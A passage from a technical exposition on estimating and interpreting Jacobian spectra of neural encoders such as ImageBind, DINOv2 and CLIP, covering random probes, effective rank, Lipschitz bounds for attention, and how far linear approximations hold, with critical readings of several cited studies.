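| Average of the two | 3.12, −0.36 | −0.06, 0.45 | 0, 0 |
| J^T | 3, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

This pair is much luckier than most. After P probes, the typical error is √((n + 1)/P) times the size of J, which for two probes of the toy is 122%. For ImageBind, an error of 10% would take about 102,500 probes, while 1,024 ordinary reverse passes give J exactly. Nobody should recover a single Jacobian this way. But the same reasoning also gives

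E[g·g^T] = J^T J and E[‖g‖²] = s1² + … + sn²,

and these can need far fewer probes.

The average of ‖g‖² over P probes is the Hutchinson estimator of Σs², the overall sensitivity. Its typical relative error is √(2/(r·P)), where r = (Σs²)²/Σs⁴ is roughly the number of directions that share the response. If r is 40, ten probes typically estimate the sum to within about 7%. The toy has r = 1.06 because one gain dominates, so a single probe is typically off by 138%. Using random signs, +1 or −1, instead of normal numbers never increases the typical error and sometimes removes it. For the toy at the origin, every choice of signs gives exactly 9 + 0.25 = 9.25.

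### Averaging over many images

J^T J has 23 billion entries for pixels, but it can be small for one vector inside the network. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, estimated it for DINOv2-S, a small image encoder with 12 blocks. Their input was a patch vector after the first block, and their output was the final class token, each with 384 numbers. One reverse pass gives a g for every patch. They averaged g·g^T over the patches, over four crops from each of 100 unlabelled photographs, and over eight probes per crop. The resulting 384 by 384 matrix, M, estimates the average J^T J when one patch vector changes at a time.

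The fit took 3,200 reverse passes and 35 seconds on one A100 GPU. Exact matrices for the same crops would take 153,600 passes. Saini and colleagues then kept the 64 leading eigenvectors of M, which account for 76.5% of its trace.

The error in M has two parts. One comes from the choice of images and shrinks as the number of crops grows, and the other comes from the probes and shrinks as the total number of probes grows. Saini and colleagues calculate that the first is about 14% of M's size and the second is at most about 20%. Two refits with new crops and probes differed from the original by only 8.4%. Extra probes on the same crops reduce only the second part, while extra crops reduce both, so using one probe per crop gives the smallest error for a fixed number of reverse passes.

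To measure how different two pictures look, the researchers project the differences between their patch vectors onto the 64 directions the probes found and take the root mean square. Across four databases of human quality ratings, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.905 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.851 using the 64 directions in which the patch vectors vary most, and 0.772 using either all 384 directions or 64 random ones. Apart from a small adjustment to the 0.851 version, only the choice of directions changed, so this comparison is good evidence that the probes found directions that matter to people.

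The complete distance also blurs colour and compares the class tokens. Its average of 0.926 was the highest of the 16 measures compared. However, its settings were chosen partly using human ratings, including ratings from two of the four databases. It came a close second on both test sets that were not used to choose the settings.

M depends on both the encoder and the collection of photographs, so it can be inaccurate for any one image. Suppose half of the toy encoder's inputs have x3 = 1 and half have x3 = −1. The entry of J^T J for x3 is (2·x3)² = 4 in both cases, so the averaged matrix gives x3 a gain of 2, but its gain at the origin is zero. Averaging J instead of J^T J would hide the response to x3, because the derivatives 2 and −2 cancel.

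Saini and colleagues argue that one matrix works for every image. Directions fitted to a single image overlapped with the pooled ones by a median of 0.72, where 1 means identical and random directions would give 0.167. Two separate fits to the same image overlapped by only 0.69, so much of the difference is noise. But each one-image fit uses only 32 probes (eight on each of four crops), and a test that noisy could easily miss moderate differences between images. For a study of one image, it is better to compute that image's exact matrix, which takes 384 passes.

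### When derivatives are unavailable

Someone who can only query an encoder can still estimate Jv for any v with a central difference, which takes two evaluations. There is no similar shortcut for J^T u, which rules out power iteration, Lanczos and the second half of the randomised decomposition.

Random input vectors can still give the larger gains and their embedding directions u, but not the input directions v. If z is a standard normal input vector, the average of (Jz)(Jz)^T is JJ^T, whose eigenvalues are the squared gains. The typical relative error after P probes is √((r + 1)/P), which doesn't depend on the number of pixels. With r = 40, reaching a 10% error takes about 4,100 probes, or 8,200 evaluations, compared with 301,056 for the whole ImageBind Jacobian by central differences.

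Estimating sensitivity along input directions is practical when the analyst cares about only a few ways of changing the input. In *Action Jets*, Arapin, Ku and Bucher (2026) studied image generators that predict the next camera frame from the current one and an action, such as moving the camera or a robot arm. For each action axis, they ran the generator with a small positive step and a small negative step, then took the central difference of the encoded pictures. If the generator is random, both runs use the same random seed, and averaging M such pairs divides the variance of the noise by M. An analyst could apply the same method to an image encoder, which would take six evaluations with brightness, rotation and zoom as the controls.

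On synthetic scenes, Arapin and colleagues compared their estimates with exact derivatives. The cosine similarities were 0.87 for moving the camera, 0.99 for moving an object and 0.90 for moving the light. A cosine of 0.87 is an angle of about 30 degrees, so the camera estimate was fairly rough. They also found that training a generator to produce sharper pictures made its derivatives worse. Using the Jacobian of a differentiable copy of a black-box encoder carries a similar risk, because matching the encoder's outputs doesn't guarantee matching its derivatives.

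### Fitting a metric at a finite radius

Some encoders have very few inputs to begin with. Cao and Mai (2026), in *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders*, examined encoders that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector of several hundred numbers. With two inputs, J^T J has only three distinct entries. At each place p, Cao and Mai evaluated the encoder at p and at 32 points on a circle of radius r around it, between 0.1 and 1 km depending on the encoder. They then fitted the squared embedding change per squared kilometre as a function of the compass bearing θ:

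‖f(p + r·u(θ)) − f(p)‖² / r² ≈ a0 + a2·cos 2θ + b2·sin 2θ.

Here u(θ) is the unit vector with bearing θ. The angle is doubled because opposite steps have the same length under J^T J. The fitted metric has a0 + a2 and a0 − a2 on the diagonal and b2 off the diagonal. Central differences would need only four evaluations to estimate J, but the extra points also show how far the real response departs from the fitted shape.

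Choosing r involves the same trade-off between curvature and rounding as choosing a finite-difference step. Cao and Mai checked the fits against automatic differentiation at 2,340 places. The table gives the error in the ratio of the larger gain to the smaller.

| Encoder | Activation | Median error | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatCLIP ViT-L10 | sine | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| SatCLIP ViT-L40 | sine | below 0.001% | 0.24% |
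| Climplicit | sine | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| SINR cap-1000 | ReLU | below 0.001% | 1.15% |
| GeoCLIP | ReLU | 4.43% | 16.7% |

The large errors come from kinks. A ReLU unit at 0.01 has a derivative of 1, but a central difference with a step of 1 gives 0.505 because the output is zero over about half of the interval. In GeoCLIP, a median of 354 units switched on or off within the 1 km circle. When the radius was reduced to 0.3 km, that median fell to 108, and the median error within 60 degrees of the equator fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

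Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Cao and Mai used metrics fitted at 0.3 km to predict which 40 of 400 places within 1 km had the embeddings closest to that of a central place. For GeoCLIP, a median of 39 of the 40 were correct, so the metric described the encoder well at that scale, but it gives little information about how the embedding changes over a step of ten metres.

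A close fit does not guarantee accuracy either. Cao and Mai built a smooth encoder whose true ratio is 10, and the procedure returned 9.235 with almost no misfit.

### Fitting a Jacobian to existing data

Sometimes the analyst has only a stored table of inputs and outputs and cannot make new queries. Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, faced this problem with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a flat map and has no rule for placing a new point. Their method also works for similar techniques such as UMAP. For a point x at map position y, they take the nearest neighbours x_ℓ, usually about 10% of the dataset, with their map positions y_ℓ. They then choose the J that minimises

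Σ w_ℓ·‖J(x_ℓ − x) − (y_ℓ − y)‖² + α·‖J‖².

This is weighted ridge regression. The weights w_ℓ fall with distance from x, and the penalty α, 0.1 by default, keeps the solution stable when the neighbours are unevenly spread. The fit takes one linear solve and no evaluations. To test it, the researchers fit J to 70% of the neighbours and check whether it predicts the direction in which the other 30% lie on the map.

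Meneses and colleagues also compared the largest fitted gain with a simpler measure of stretching, the ratio of map distances to original distances. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 on the four datasets with at most 34 features, but from 0.37 to 0.78 on the three with 166 or more. They acknowledge that high dimensions are difficult. When there are more than 50 features, they first compress each neighbourhood, keeping 95% of its variance.

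The penalty also biases the gains toward zero. Suppose the neighbours' weighted squared displacements along one of their principal directions add up to S. For a linear map, the fit then returns S/(S + α) of the true gain, which is 80% for S = 0.4 and 9% for S = 0.01. Directions in which no neighbour differs from x get a gain of exactly zero. For ImageBind, 500 neighbours span at most 500 of the 150,528 input dimensions, so the fitted J would have a null space of more than 150,000 dimensions regardless of the encoder. The test on the remaining neighbours is unlikely to reveal these errors, because it covers only the directions in which the data vary.

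## Reading the singular values

A Jacobian's spectrum is the list of its gains, sorted from largest to smallest. ImageBind's image encoder has 1,024 gains at every image, so researchers usually reduce the list to one or two summary numbers. The same spectrum can look low-dimensional by one of these measures and high-dimensional by another.

### Summarising a spectrum

The simplest summary is the largest gain, s1, which limits how fast any small change can move the embedding. Plotting each gain divided by s1 on a logarithmic scale shows how quickly the other gains decay.

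The numerical rank is the number of gains above a stated threshold, usually a fraction of s1. The effective rank needs no threshold. It treats the gains as shares of their total, p_i = s_i/(s1 + … + sn), and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i·ln p_i).

Gains of zero add nothing to the sum, so if k gains are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, apply this formula to image generators and find that effective rank and two related measures are associated with the quality and variety of the images. They estimate only 120 gains for Stable Diffusion, so the effective rank they report for it can't exceed 120.

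The participation ratio, (Σs)²/Σs², also equals k for k equal gains, and some papers call it the effective rank too. The r in the error formula for random probes is the participation ratio of the squared gains, (Σs²)²/Σs⁴.

Suppose an encoder has 10 gains of 1 and 1,014 gains of 0.01.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Numerical rank, threshold 10% of s1 | 10 |
| Numerical rank, threshold 0.1% of s1 | 1,024 |
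| Effective rank (entropy formula) | 205 |
| Participation ratio of the gains | 40 |
| Participation ratio of the squared gains | 10.2 |

The small gains make up half of Σs but only 1% of Σs², so squaring the gains changes the effective rank considerably. The squared version better describes the response to random noise, because the embedding's average squared movement depends on Σs². Effective ranks reported without their formulas are close to useless for comparing papers.

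### Why "null" needs a threshold

ImageBind's Jacobian has at least 149,504 null dimensions, and many of the remaining directions may have gains small enough to count as null too. By default, the rank functions in NumPy and PyTorch ignore gains below the product of s1, the larger matrix dimension and the machine precision. For ImageBind, this threshold is 1.8% of s1 in 32 bits and about 3 × 10^-11 of s1 in 64 bits, so the same encoder can appear to have quite different ranks depending on the number format.

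ImageBind's smallest gain also provides a rough estimate of the rounding error. The embedding has length 1, so this gain would be exactly zero without rounding. Any nonzero value that the decomposition of J returns for it is rounding error, and other gains of about that size are not trustworthy.

A threshold based on the intended use is usually more informative. If the analyst cares about steps of length up to a, and embedding changes smaller than δ don't matter, directions with gains below δ/a can count as null. Any such step within the span of those directions moves the embedding by less than δ, to first order. In the example above, with a = 2 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.025 and the normal space has 10 dimensions. Lowering δ to 0.01 increases the number of dimensions to 1,024.

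The normal part of a change d is the sum of (v_i·d)·v_i over the directions v_i whose singular values are above the threshold. Subtracting that sum from d gives the null part, so the split doesn't require a basis for the null space. Subtracting a random vector's normal part from the vector gives a random null direction.

Some null directions can be identified without a singular-value threshold. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that a vision transformer's first layer is linear and must discard information if a patch contains more numbers than the vector that replaces it. In ViT-B/32, a patch has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers and its vector has 768, so each patch has at least 2,304 dimensions along which a change of any size has no effect on the embedding. ImageBind's patches have 588 numbers and its patch vectors have 1,280, so its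 first layer need not discard anything. Its null space may come entirely from later layers, where moving along a null direction generally leaves the embedding unchanged only to first order.

### Rates of change in ImageBind

To measure sensitivity over a finite distance, Salman and colleagues define the local directional Lipschitz constant. For a unit direction v and a range ε, it is the smallest L for which

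‖f(x + βv) − f(x + αv)‖ ≤ L·|β − α|

whenever α and β both lie between −ε and ε. If f is smooth, L is the largest value of ‖J(x + tv)·v‖ for t in that range, and as ε shrinks it approaches ‖Jv‖. For a singular vector, that limit is the gain. In the toy encoder f(x1, x2, x3) = (3·x1, 0.5·x2 + x3²), the x3 direction has a gain of zero at the origin but a constant of 2ε. A computer can only compare finitely many pairs of α and β, so in exact arithmetic an estimate of L is a lower bound.

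Salman and colleagues plotted ImageBind's spectrum for one photograph, and a few directions dominate it. The spectrum differs at the image they produced by matching another picture's embedding. They then estimated the constant along random directions, along 10,000 random directions within the null space, and along the directions that gradient descent follows when matching an embedding. The estimates along the gradient descent directions were about two orders of magnitude higher than those along random directions and about four orders of magnitude higher than those along null-space directions.

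The first gap is mostly a matter of dimension. A random unit vector v in m dimensions has E[v·v^T] = I/m, so

E[‖Jv‖²] = (s1² + … + sn²)/m = ‖J‖_F²/m,

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared gains. The root-mean-square gain in a random direction is therefore ‖J‖_F/√m, and for ImageBind √m is about 388. On average, only 0.7% of a random vector's squared length lies in the 1,024-dimensional normal space, and the rest has no first-order effect.

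The matching gradient, by contrast, favours sensitive directions by construction. If e is the difference between the current embedding and the target, the gradient is

J^T e = Σ s_i·(u_i·e)·v_i,

which weights each input direction by its gain. If e has components of similar size along all the u's, the rate along the gradient is about √(Σs⁴/Σs²). Dividing by the random-direction gain gives a ratio of √(m/r), with r the participation ratio of the squared gains. Even a completely flat spectrum, with r = 1,024, would give a ratio of 12. A single dominant gain would give 388, and a ratio of 100 corresponds to r = 15. So the two orders of magnitude agree with the few dominant directions in the plot, and they are not separate evidence that the encoder is unusually fragile. The value of 15 is only a rough guide, since "two orders of magnitude" is approximate and e needn't be evenly spread.

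The other gap, between random and null directions, depends heavily on how the researchers measured it. J predicts a rate of zero in the null space, so any measured rate comes from curvature, rounding or errors in the computed null space. Cao and Mai note that rounding can dominate at very small radii. An analyst can separate the two main causes by halving ε, since the null rate roughly halves if it comes from curvature and roughly doubles if it comes from rounding. The "four orders of magnitude" figure compares a real gain with a measurement floor that depends on ε and the number format. It confirms that the null directions have very little effect, but another laboratory could get a different ratio for the same encoder.

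### How units change the spectrum

A gain is an embedding change per unit of input length, so its value depends on how the analyst measures length. Gains for pixels on a 0-to-255 scale are 255 times smaller than for the same pixels on a 0-to-1 scale. Gains also depend on the number of pixels. Suppose an analyst doubles an image's width and height by repeating pixels, and has the encoder first average each two-by-two block. The embedding stays the same, but every gain halves, because the same visible change now covers four times as many pixels and has twice the length.

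Converting gains to pixel levels makes them easier to interpret. An image change with a root-mean-square size of one level out of 255 has length 388/255 = 1.52 on ImageBind's 0-to-1 scale. If the change lies entirely along a singular vector with a gain of 0.1, the embedding moves by about 0.15 per level.

Rescaling every input number by the same factor doesn't change the decay or effective rank. Uneven rescaling can change which direction has the largest singular value. In the toy encoder, measuring x2 in units ten times as large raises its gain from 0.5 to 5, above the 3 for x1, and the effective rank rises from 1.51 to 1.94. The null direction is still the x3 axis, because a change that has no effect on the embedding has none in any units, so the null space never depends on them. The normal space can, because it is defined as perpendicular to the null space, and perpendicularity depends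 on the metric.

If some changes are more visible than others, an analyst can measure the squared length of a change d as d^T G d, where G is a positive-definite matrix that gives visible changes more weight. The gains are then the singular values of J·G^(-1/2). The ordinary spectrum uses G = I, so a change to one pixel counts the same as a smooth brightness shift of the same length across the whole picture, though few people would find the two equally noticeable.

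### From gains to noise and class scores

Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number moves the embedding by an average squared distance of σ²·‖J‖_F², to first order, where ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses this relation to study models that predict future embeddings from actions. Training with noisy images lowered ‖J‖_F² on every task, as estimated with both finite differences and random probes. The paper adds that such local measurements do not establish task performance or global robustness.

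In their work on zero-shot classification, Salman and colleagues use the Jacobian to predict how noise affects the margin between two classes with text embeddings t0 and t1. Under the linear approximation the margin is normally distributed, with mean f(x)·(t0 − t1) and variance

σ²·‖J^T(t0 − t1)‖².

A single reverse pass gives J^T(t0 − t1), so this prediction needs no singular values. A large gain may be irrelevant to a decision. If u1 is perpendicular to t0 − t1, moving the input along v1 changes the embedding quickly without changing the margin.

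In the toy encoder with the score 1 − z2, for example, the largest gain, 3, belongs to x1, which has no effect on the score. For noise with σ = 1 around the origin, the formula gives the score a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the decision should change about 2% of the time. It changes about 35% of the time, mostly because of the square term in x3. The formula is exact for a linear encoder, but for a nonlinear one, σ has to be small enough that the encoder is nearly linear over the range of the noise.

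### What a single norm leaves out

Researchers often measure sensitivity by ‖J‖_F alone, which doesn't show how the gains are distributed. An encoder with one gain of 10 and another with 100 gains of 1 both have a norm of 10, and random noise moves their embeddings by the same average squared distance. But a unit step in the input can move the first embedding by as much as 10 and the second by at most 1.

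Rajput (2026) argues in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* that a small norm can also accompany a poor arrangement of the classes. Rajput used five methods to train a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Virtual adversarial training encourages the model to keep its predictions the same under a small worst-case change, and adversarial training uses images altered to cause errors. Encoder matching penalises the distance between clean and noisy embeddings. The layout score divides the average distance between embeddings of the same class by the average distance between class centres, so lower is better. The accuracies are for a simple classifier trained on the sixth layer.

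| Training method | Jacobian norm | Layout score, clean images | Accuracy, clean images | Share of accuracy kept at noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.6 | 1.093 | 68.2% | 52% |
| Two views, no matching | 13.1 | 1.074 | 78.7% | 86% |
| Encoder matching | 8.1 | 0.904 | 79.6% | 83% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.0 | 1.276 | 78.8% | 71% |
| Adversarial | 3.0 | 1.353 | 67.3% | 86% |

Adversarial training gives the lowest norm and the worst layout. Rajput attributes this to adversarial training suppressing sensitivity along the attacked direction while leaving it in others. The supporting theory covers a linear model with Gaussian data, so for this network the explanation is a hypothesis that fits the measurements.

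The clean layout score describes how a whole dataset's embeddings are spread out when no input is changed, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training made the local geometry worse. When Rajput added noise, the encoder with the small norm held up better. Its layout score rose from 1.353 to 1.892 at noise 0.2, while the ordinary encoder's rose from 1.093 to 2.468. The ordinary encoder's score was already the worse of the two at noise 0.1. Layout also doesn't reliably predict accuracy, since virtual adversarial training has a worse layout than ordinary training but is about ten points more accurate.

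The last column gives better evidence against relying on the norm. Virtual adversarial training has less than half the norm of two-view training but loses about twice as much of its accuracy under noise. Only the adversarial figures for norm and clean layout are averages over several training runs, so some of the other differences could be due to chance.

Scale could also be distorting the comparison. Multiplying every embedding by 0.1 divides the norm by ten but doesn't change the layout score or what a classifier can learn from the embeddings. Training can change the scale a lot. When Rajput fine-tuned a larger pretrained transformer with encoder matching, the average distance between class centres more than doubled. Anyone comparing norms across encoders should first divide each norm by a typical distance between that encoder's embeddings, or scale all embeddings to length 1.

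### Effective rank and concept binding

Chung and Kim estimated 32 gains on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and averaged the participation ratio, (Σs)²/Σs², which can be at most 32. They call this the Jacobian effective rank, although it isn't the entropy formula. They found a strong correlation between this measure and a shape-matching task. Multiplying all the gains by a constant would not affect the correlation, because the ratio depends only on the gains' relative sizes.

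The task tests concept binding, which here means representing which shape is in which position. Each query comes with four candidate pictures. The three wrong ones have the query's shapes swapped or one shape repeated. The encoder's choice is the picture whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the query's.

Barlow Twins and VICReg, two encoders trained to reduce redundancy between embedding numbers, had effective ranks of 28.8 and scored 44.6% and 43.6%. The three OpenAI CLIP models had ranks between 18.7 and 21.7 and scored between 12.6% and 13.8%. Chung and Kim ran several checks on the overall correlation of 0.69:

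| Check | Correlation with binding accuracy |
|---|---|
| Controlling for embedding size | 0.69 |
| Controlling for number of parameters | 0.54 |
| Ranks measured on images of random noise | 0.62 |
| Rank-order correlation, photographs | 0.60 |
| Rank-order correlation, noise images | 0.38 |
| Ranks of untrained copies of the networks | −0.16 |

The untrained copies serve as a control and show that the architecture's initial effective rank doesn't explain the result. They also show that a high rank alone isn't evidence of good binding, because untrained networks average 30.9 out of a possible 32 and are unlikely to be the best at binding. Training lowered the rank of every encoder when measured on noise images.

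Three encoders strongly influence the correlation. All are ResNet-50 networks, an older convolutional design, and they have the three highest scores and the three highest effective ranks. Leaving them out of the published results reduces the correlation from 0.69 to about 0.46, so the rank explains about 21% of the variation instead of 47%. No other encoder in the study is a ResNet-50, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rank from that of the design.

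Guessing would give a score of 25%. Five of the 26 encoders score above that and 21 score below it. With 500 trials, a score of 13% is much too low to be bad luck, so the low-scoring encoders are systematically biased toward the wrong pictures. Over most of the range, a higher score therefore reflects a weaker bias toward the wrong pictures.

Chung and Kim made the finding more convincing with a second test, which measured how often each of 13 versions of CLIP preferred a photograph's correct caption to a subtly wrong one. The correlation with effective rank was again 0.69, and it was 0.70 after controlling for architecture and ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.34 after controlling for architecture and effective rank, which could easily be chance with 13 models. All 13 come from one family, so the result supports using effective rank to compare similar models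 more than very different ones. Chung and Kim advise against treating effective rank as a universal measure of quality.

### Gains as a measure of word importance

Gains can also rank the parts of a single input. In their 2024 preprint on transformers, Benfenati and colleagues computed a pullback metric for each token vector in a sentence and used the metric's largest eigenvalue, which is the square of the largest gain, as the token's importance. They tested this on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,147 sentences in which annotators marked the words that justified an offensive or hateful label. For each sentence, they calculated the cosine similarity between a method's word scores and the share of annotators who marked each word.

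| Method | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pullback eigenvalue | 0.707 | 0.302 |
| Relevancy (uses attention and gradients) | 0.700 | 0.315 |
| Attention Rollout (uses attention only) | 0.583 | 0.318 |

Benfenati and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective than both alternatives. The lead over Attention Rollout is convincing, but the lead over Relevancy is only 0.007, about 2% of the spread between sentences. They don't specify whether they averaged over the 1,924 test sentences or the whole dataset. For the test sentences, the standard error of the difference between two independent averages would be about 0.010, which is larger than the lead over Relevancy. For the whole dataset, it would be about 0.003, making that lead slightly more than two standard errors.

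All three methods scored the same sentences, so the right test is a paired one, which compares the methods sentence by sentence. Neither calculation does this, and the averages and standard deviations aren't enough to run one. Even if a paired test found that the difference was real, 0.007 would be too small to matter much in practice.

The similarities are also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If annotators unanimously mark k of a sentence's n words, giving every word the same importance produces a cosine similarity of √(k/n). That is 0.5 when they mark a quarter of the words and 0.71 when they mark half. So an average of 0.7 could mean that the importance scores pick out the right words, or just that annotators marked a large share of them.

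The comparison is also conceptually difficult because a gain measures how the output responds to a small change in a token's vector, whereas annotators judge whether the word is a reason for the label. An insult can be decisive even if small changes to its vector make no difference, because the model would still recognise it as an insult. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Benfenati and colleagues omitted the HateXplain comparison from the main text and left explaining a model's sensitivity to its input features for future work.

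## Measuring how far the linear description holds

A gain is a rate of change at a single input x. The range of validity is the distance from x, in a stated direction, within which the error of the linear prediction stays below a stated limit. An analyst has to measure this range, because no formula gives a useful value for a large trained encoder. Two directions at the same input can have very different ranges.

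### A measurement procedure

The analyst first chooses unit directions v. A reasonable set is the ten input directions with the largest gains, twenty random directions, twenty random directions in the null space, and the matching direction J^T e, where e is a target embedding minus the current one.

The next step is to evaluate f at x + tv and x − tv for t = 1/64, 1/32 and so on up to 128, which takes about 1,400 evaluations. At each distance the relative error is

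E(t) = ‖f(x + tv) − f(x) − t·Jv‖ / (t·‖Jv‖).

With a tolerance of 10%, the range is the largest t for which E stays below 0.1 at every distance up to t. Rounding can raise E at very short distances, so those readings don't count. At long distances, some pixel values fall outside the interval from 0 to 1, so the result describes the encoder's behavior on inputs that aren't real pictures.

In a null direction, Jv is zero, so E is undefined. An absolute limit works instead, such as the distance at which the embedding has moved by 0.05.

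A small error along v says little about J in other directions. To check those, the analyst recomputes J at a few of the points x + tv and compares its k leading input directions with those at x. If the columns of V_0 and V_t hold the two sets, the overlap is

‖V_0^T V_t‖_F² / k,

which is 1 when they span the same subspace. For ImageBind with k = 10, two random subspaces would have an overlap of about 0.00007. It is best to choose k so that the spectrum has a clear gap after the k-th gain. Otherwise two directions with nearly equal gains can swap places, and the overlap falls although the encoder has hardly changed.

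### The range on the toy encoder

In the toy encoder f(x1, x2, x3) = (3·x1, 0.5·x2 + x3²), a step of any length t from the origin along x1 changes the embedding by (3t, 0), which is exactly the change given by J. Along x3, J gives a change of zero, but the true change is t². If changes below 0.01 don't matter, the linear description holds along x3 for steps shorter than 0.1.

| Distance t along x3 | Predicted change | True change | Smaller gain at that point | Turn of its input direction |
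|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 22° |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 63° |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 76° |

At t = 0.25 the embedding has barely moved, but one of the two sensitive directions has already turned by 45 degrees. A Jacobian estimate can therefore become inaccurate well before the embedding moves noticeably. At about t = 1.48 the smaller gain overtakes the gain of 3, and the leading direction jumps by 90 degrees even though f is smooth there.

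The range also depends on the starting point. From (0, 0, 1), the linear description of a further step t along x3 has a relative error of t/2, so the range at 10% error is 0.2. From (0, 0, 0.1), the error is 5t and the range is only 0.02.

For a single output number, such as a class margin, *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes measuring normalised curvature, C, which is the size of the second derivatives divided by the length of the gradient. By Taylor's theorem, the linear prediction for a short step of length t along the gradient has a relative error of at most about C·t/2. This bound is a worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. For the toy's second embedding number, C is 4 at the origin, so the bound guarantees an error within 10% only for steps up to about 0.05, but the gradient there points along x2, where the linear prediction never fails.

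### Where the curvature comes from

A network built only from linear maps and ReLU units is exactly linear within each region of input space where no unit switches on or off. A standard vision transformer has no such regions, because softmax attention, layer normalisation and GELU all curve f everywhere. Salman and colleagues base their piecewise-linear account of vision transformers on the ReLU case, allowing for some error from softmax. Their account is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy has to be measured.

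GELU is probably the least important of the three. Its second derivative is 0.80 when a unit's input is zero but only about 0.03 in magnitude when the input is 3 or −3, so units far from zero act almost linearly. Replacing GELU with ReLU would not make the range much easier to predict. A transformer of ImageBind's size has millions of these units per image, so even a short step would cross many region boundaries, and J would change in many small jumps instead of smoothly.

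Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. This is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the input, and the final scaling of an embedding to length 1 is nonlinear for the same reason. Suppose every earlier layer were exactly linear, and a step moved the unscaled embedding h at right angles to itself by 20% of its length. The scaled embedding z would turn by 11 degrees, and the prediction from its Jacobian would be 10% off. After a turn of 60 degrees, the error would be 58%. An analyst can measure the linear range on both h and z to see how much of the error comes from the final scaling.

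Attention replaces each token vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of dot products between tokens, so both the weights and the vectors they multiply depend on the input x.

### Proofs about attention layers

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which its output can change. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents this result as current.

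Three tokens of one number each, 0, 10 and −10, illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the score of each pair is their product. The first token is 0, so all its scores are 0, it attends equally to all three tokens, and its output is their average, 0. If the first token rises above 0, its weights shift quickly towards the 10. Its output's rate of change at 0 is the variance of the tokens plus the weight the first token gives itself, or 66.7 + 0.3 = 67. With the other tokens at 100 and −100, the rate would be about 6,667, and it grows without limit as the tokens spread further apart.

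This example also shows why a steep response can have a short range. The output is an average of the tokens, so it can never exceed 10, and it cannot keep rising at a slope of 67. At t = 0.05, the linear prediction is 3.35 and the true output is 3.21. At t = 0.15, the prediction is 10.05 and the true output is 7.46.

Layer normalisation keeps token vectors within a fixed radius, so the constant is finite in a real transformer. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens within a fixed radius it grows at most like √n, and that some inputs reach this growth at practical lengths. On ordinary text in BERT, they measured growth closer to n^(1/4). In the trained GPT-2, growth was sometimes faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also had token vectors with larger norms. In an image encoder with a fixed number of patches, the constant can't grow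 with n, but it still depends on the radius and the weights.

A bound that holds for every input within a radius is necessarily loose for most of them. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived one that uses the actual attention weights at x. For one attention head,

‖J_att‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖·(‖P‖ + 2·‖X‖²·‖A‖·max_i ‖M(P_i)‖).

Here ‖·‖ denotes the largest singular value. X holds the tokens, P holds the attention weights, A is the matrix that produces the scores, and W_V is the matrix that produces the vectors to be averaged. M(P_i) is the Jacobian of the softmax for token i, and its norm is at most 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) also proves this bound and extends it to other norms. The norm is 1/2 when two tokens share the attention equally, 0.18 when their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when one token receives all the attention.

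On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this bound was tighter than the earlier ones across the heads and layers of a large vision transformer. It also suggests that curvature is more likely where a head splits its attention between two tokens, because its output can then change quickly with the input. A head with nearly all its attention on one token behaves almost like a fixed linear map.

How far the linear description holds depends on how fast J changes, which none of these constants measures. A linear map with a gain of 100, for example, has a large Lipschitz constant, but its J never changes, so the description holds at any distance. Theory is less helpful for bounding how fast J changes. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) proves that when inputs and weights are bounded, the second derivatives of a transformer layer are bounded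 too. If B were such a bound for a whole encoder, the linear approximation's error for a step of length t would be at most B·t²/2. But the proof shows only that a bound exists and doesn't give a useful value for a trained model.

Combining layers makes the problem worse, because the standard bound for a stack is the product of its layers' bounds. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 3, the product would be about 2 × 10^15. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes even constraining a transformer's Lipschitz constant as an open problem. For now, measurement is much more informative than these bounds.

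### Evidence from the path to a matched image

Salman and colleagues altered one picture so that its ImageBind embedding matched another's, then followed the straight line in input space from the original picture to the altered one. For the one pair they plot, the cosine similarity between embeddings along this line and the embedding at either end changes roughly linearly. This is decent evidence that the embedding moves gradually.

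It is a weak test of the Jacobian, though, because the plot doesn't compare the embeddings with f(x) + Jd, and a steady response would make the cosine follow a curve rather than a straight line. If an embedding of length 1 turns through 60 degrees at constant speed, its cosine with the starting point is 0.87 halfway, while a straight line would give 0.75. No smooth encoder can produce a cosine that falls in an exactly straight line from 1, because the distance from the start would then have to grow like √t.

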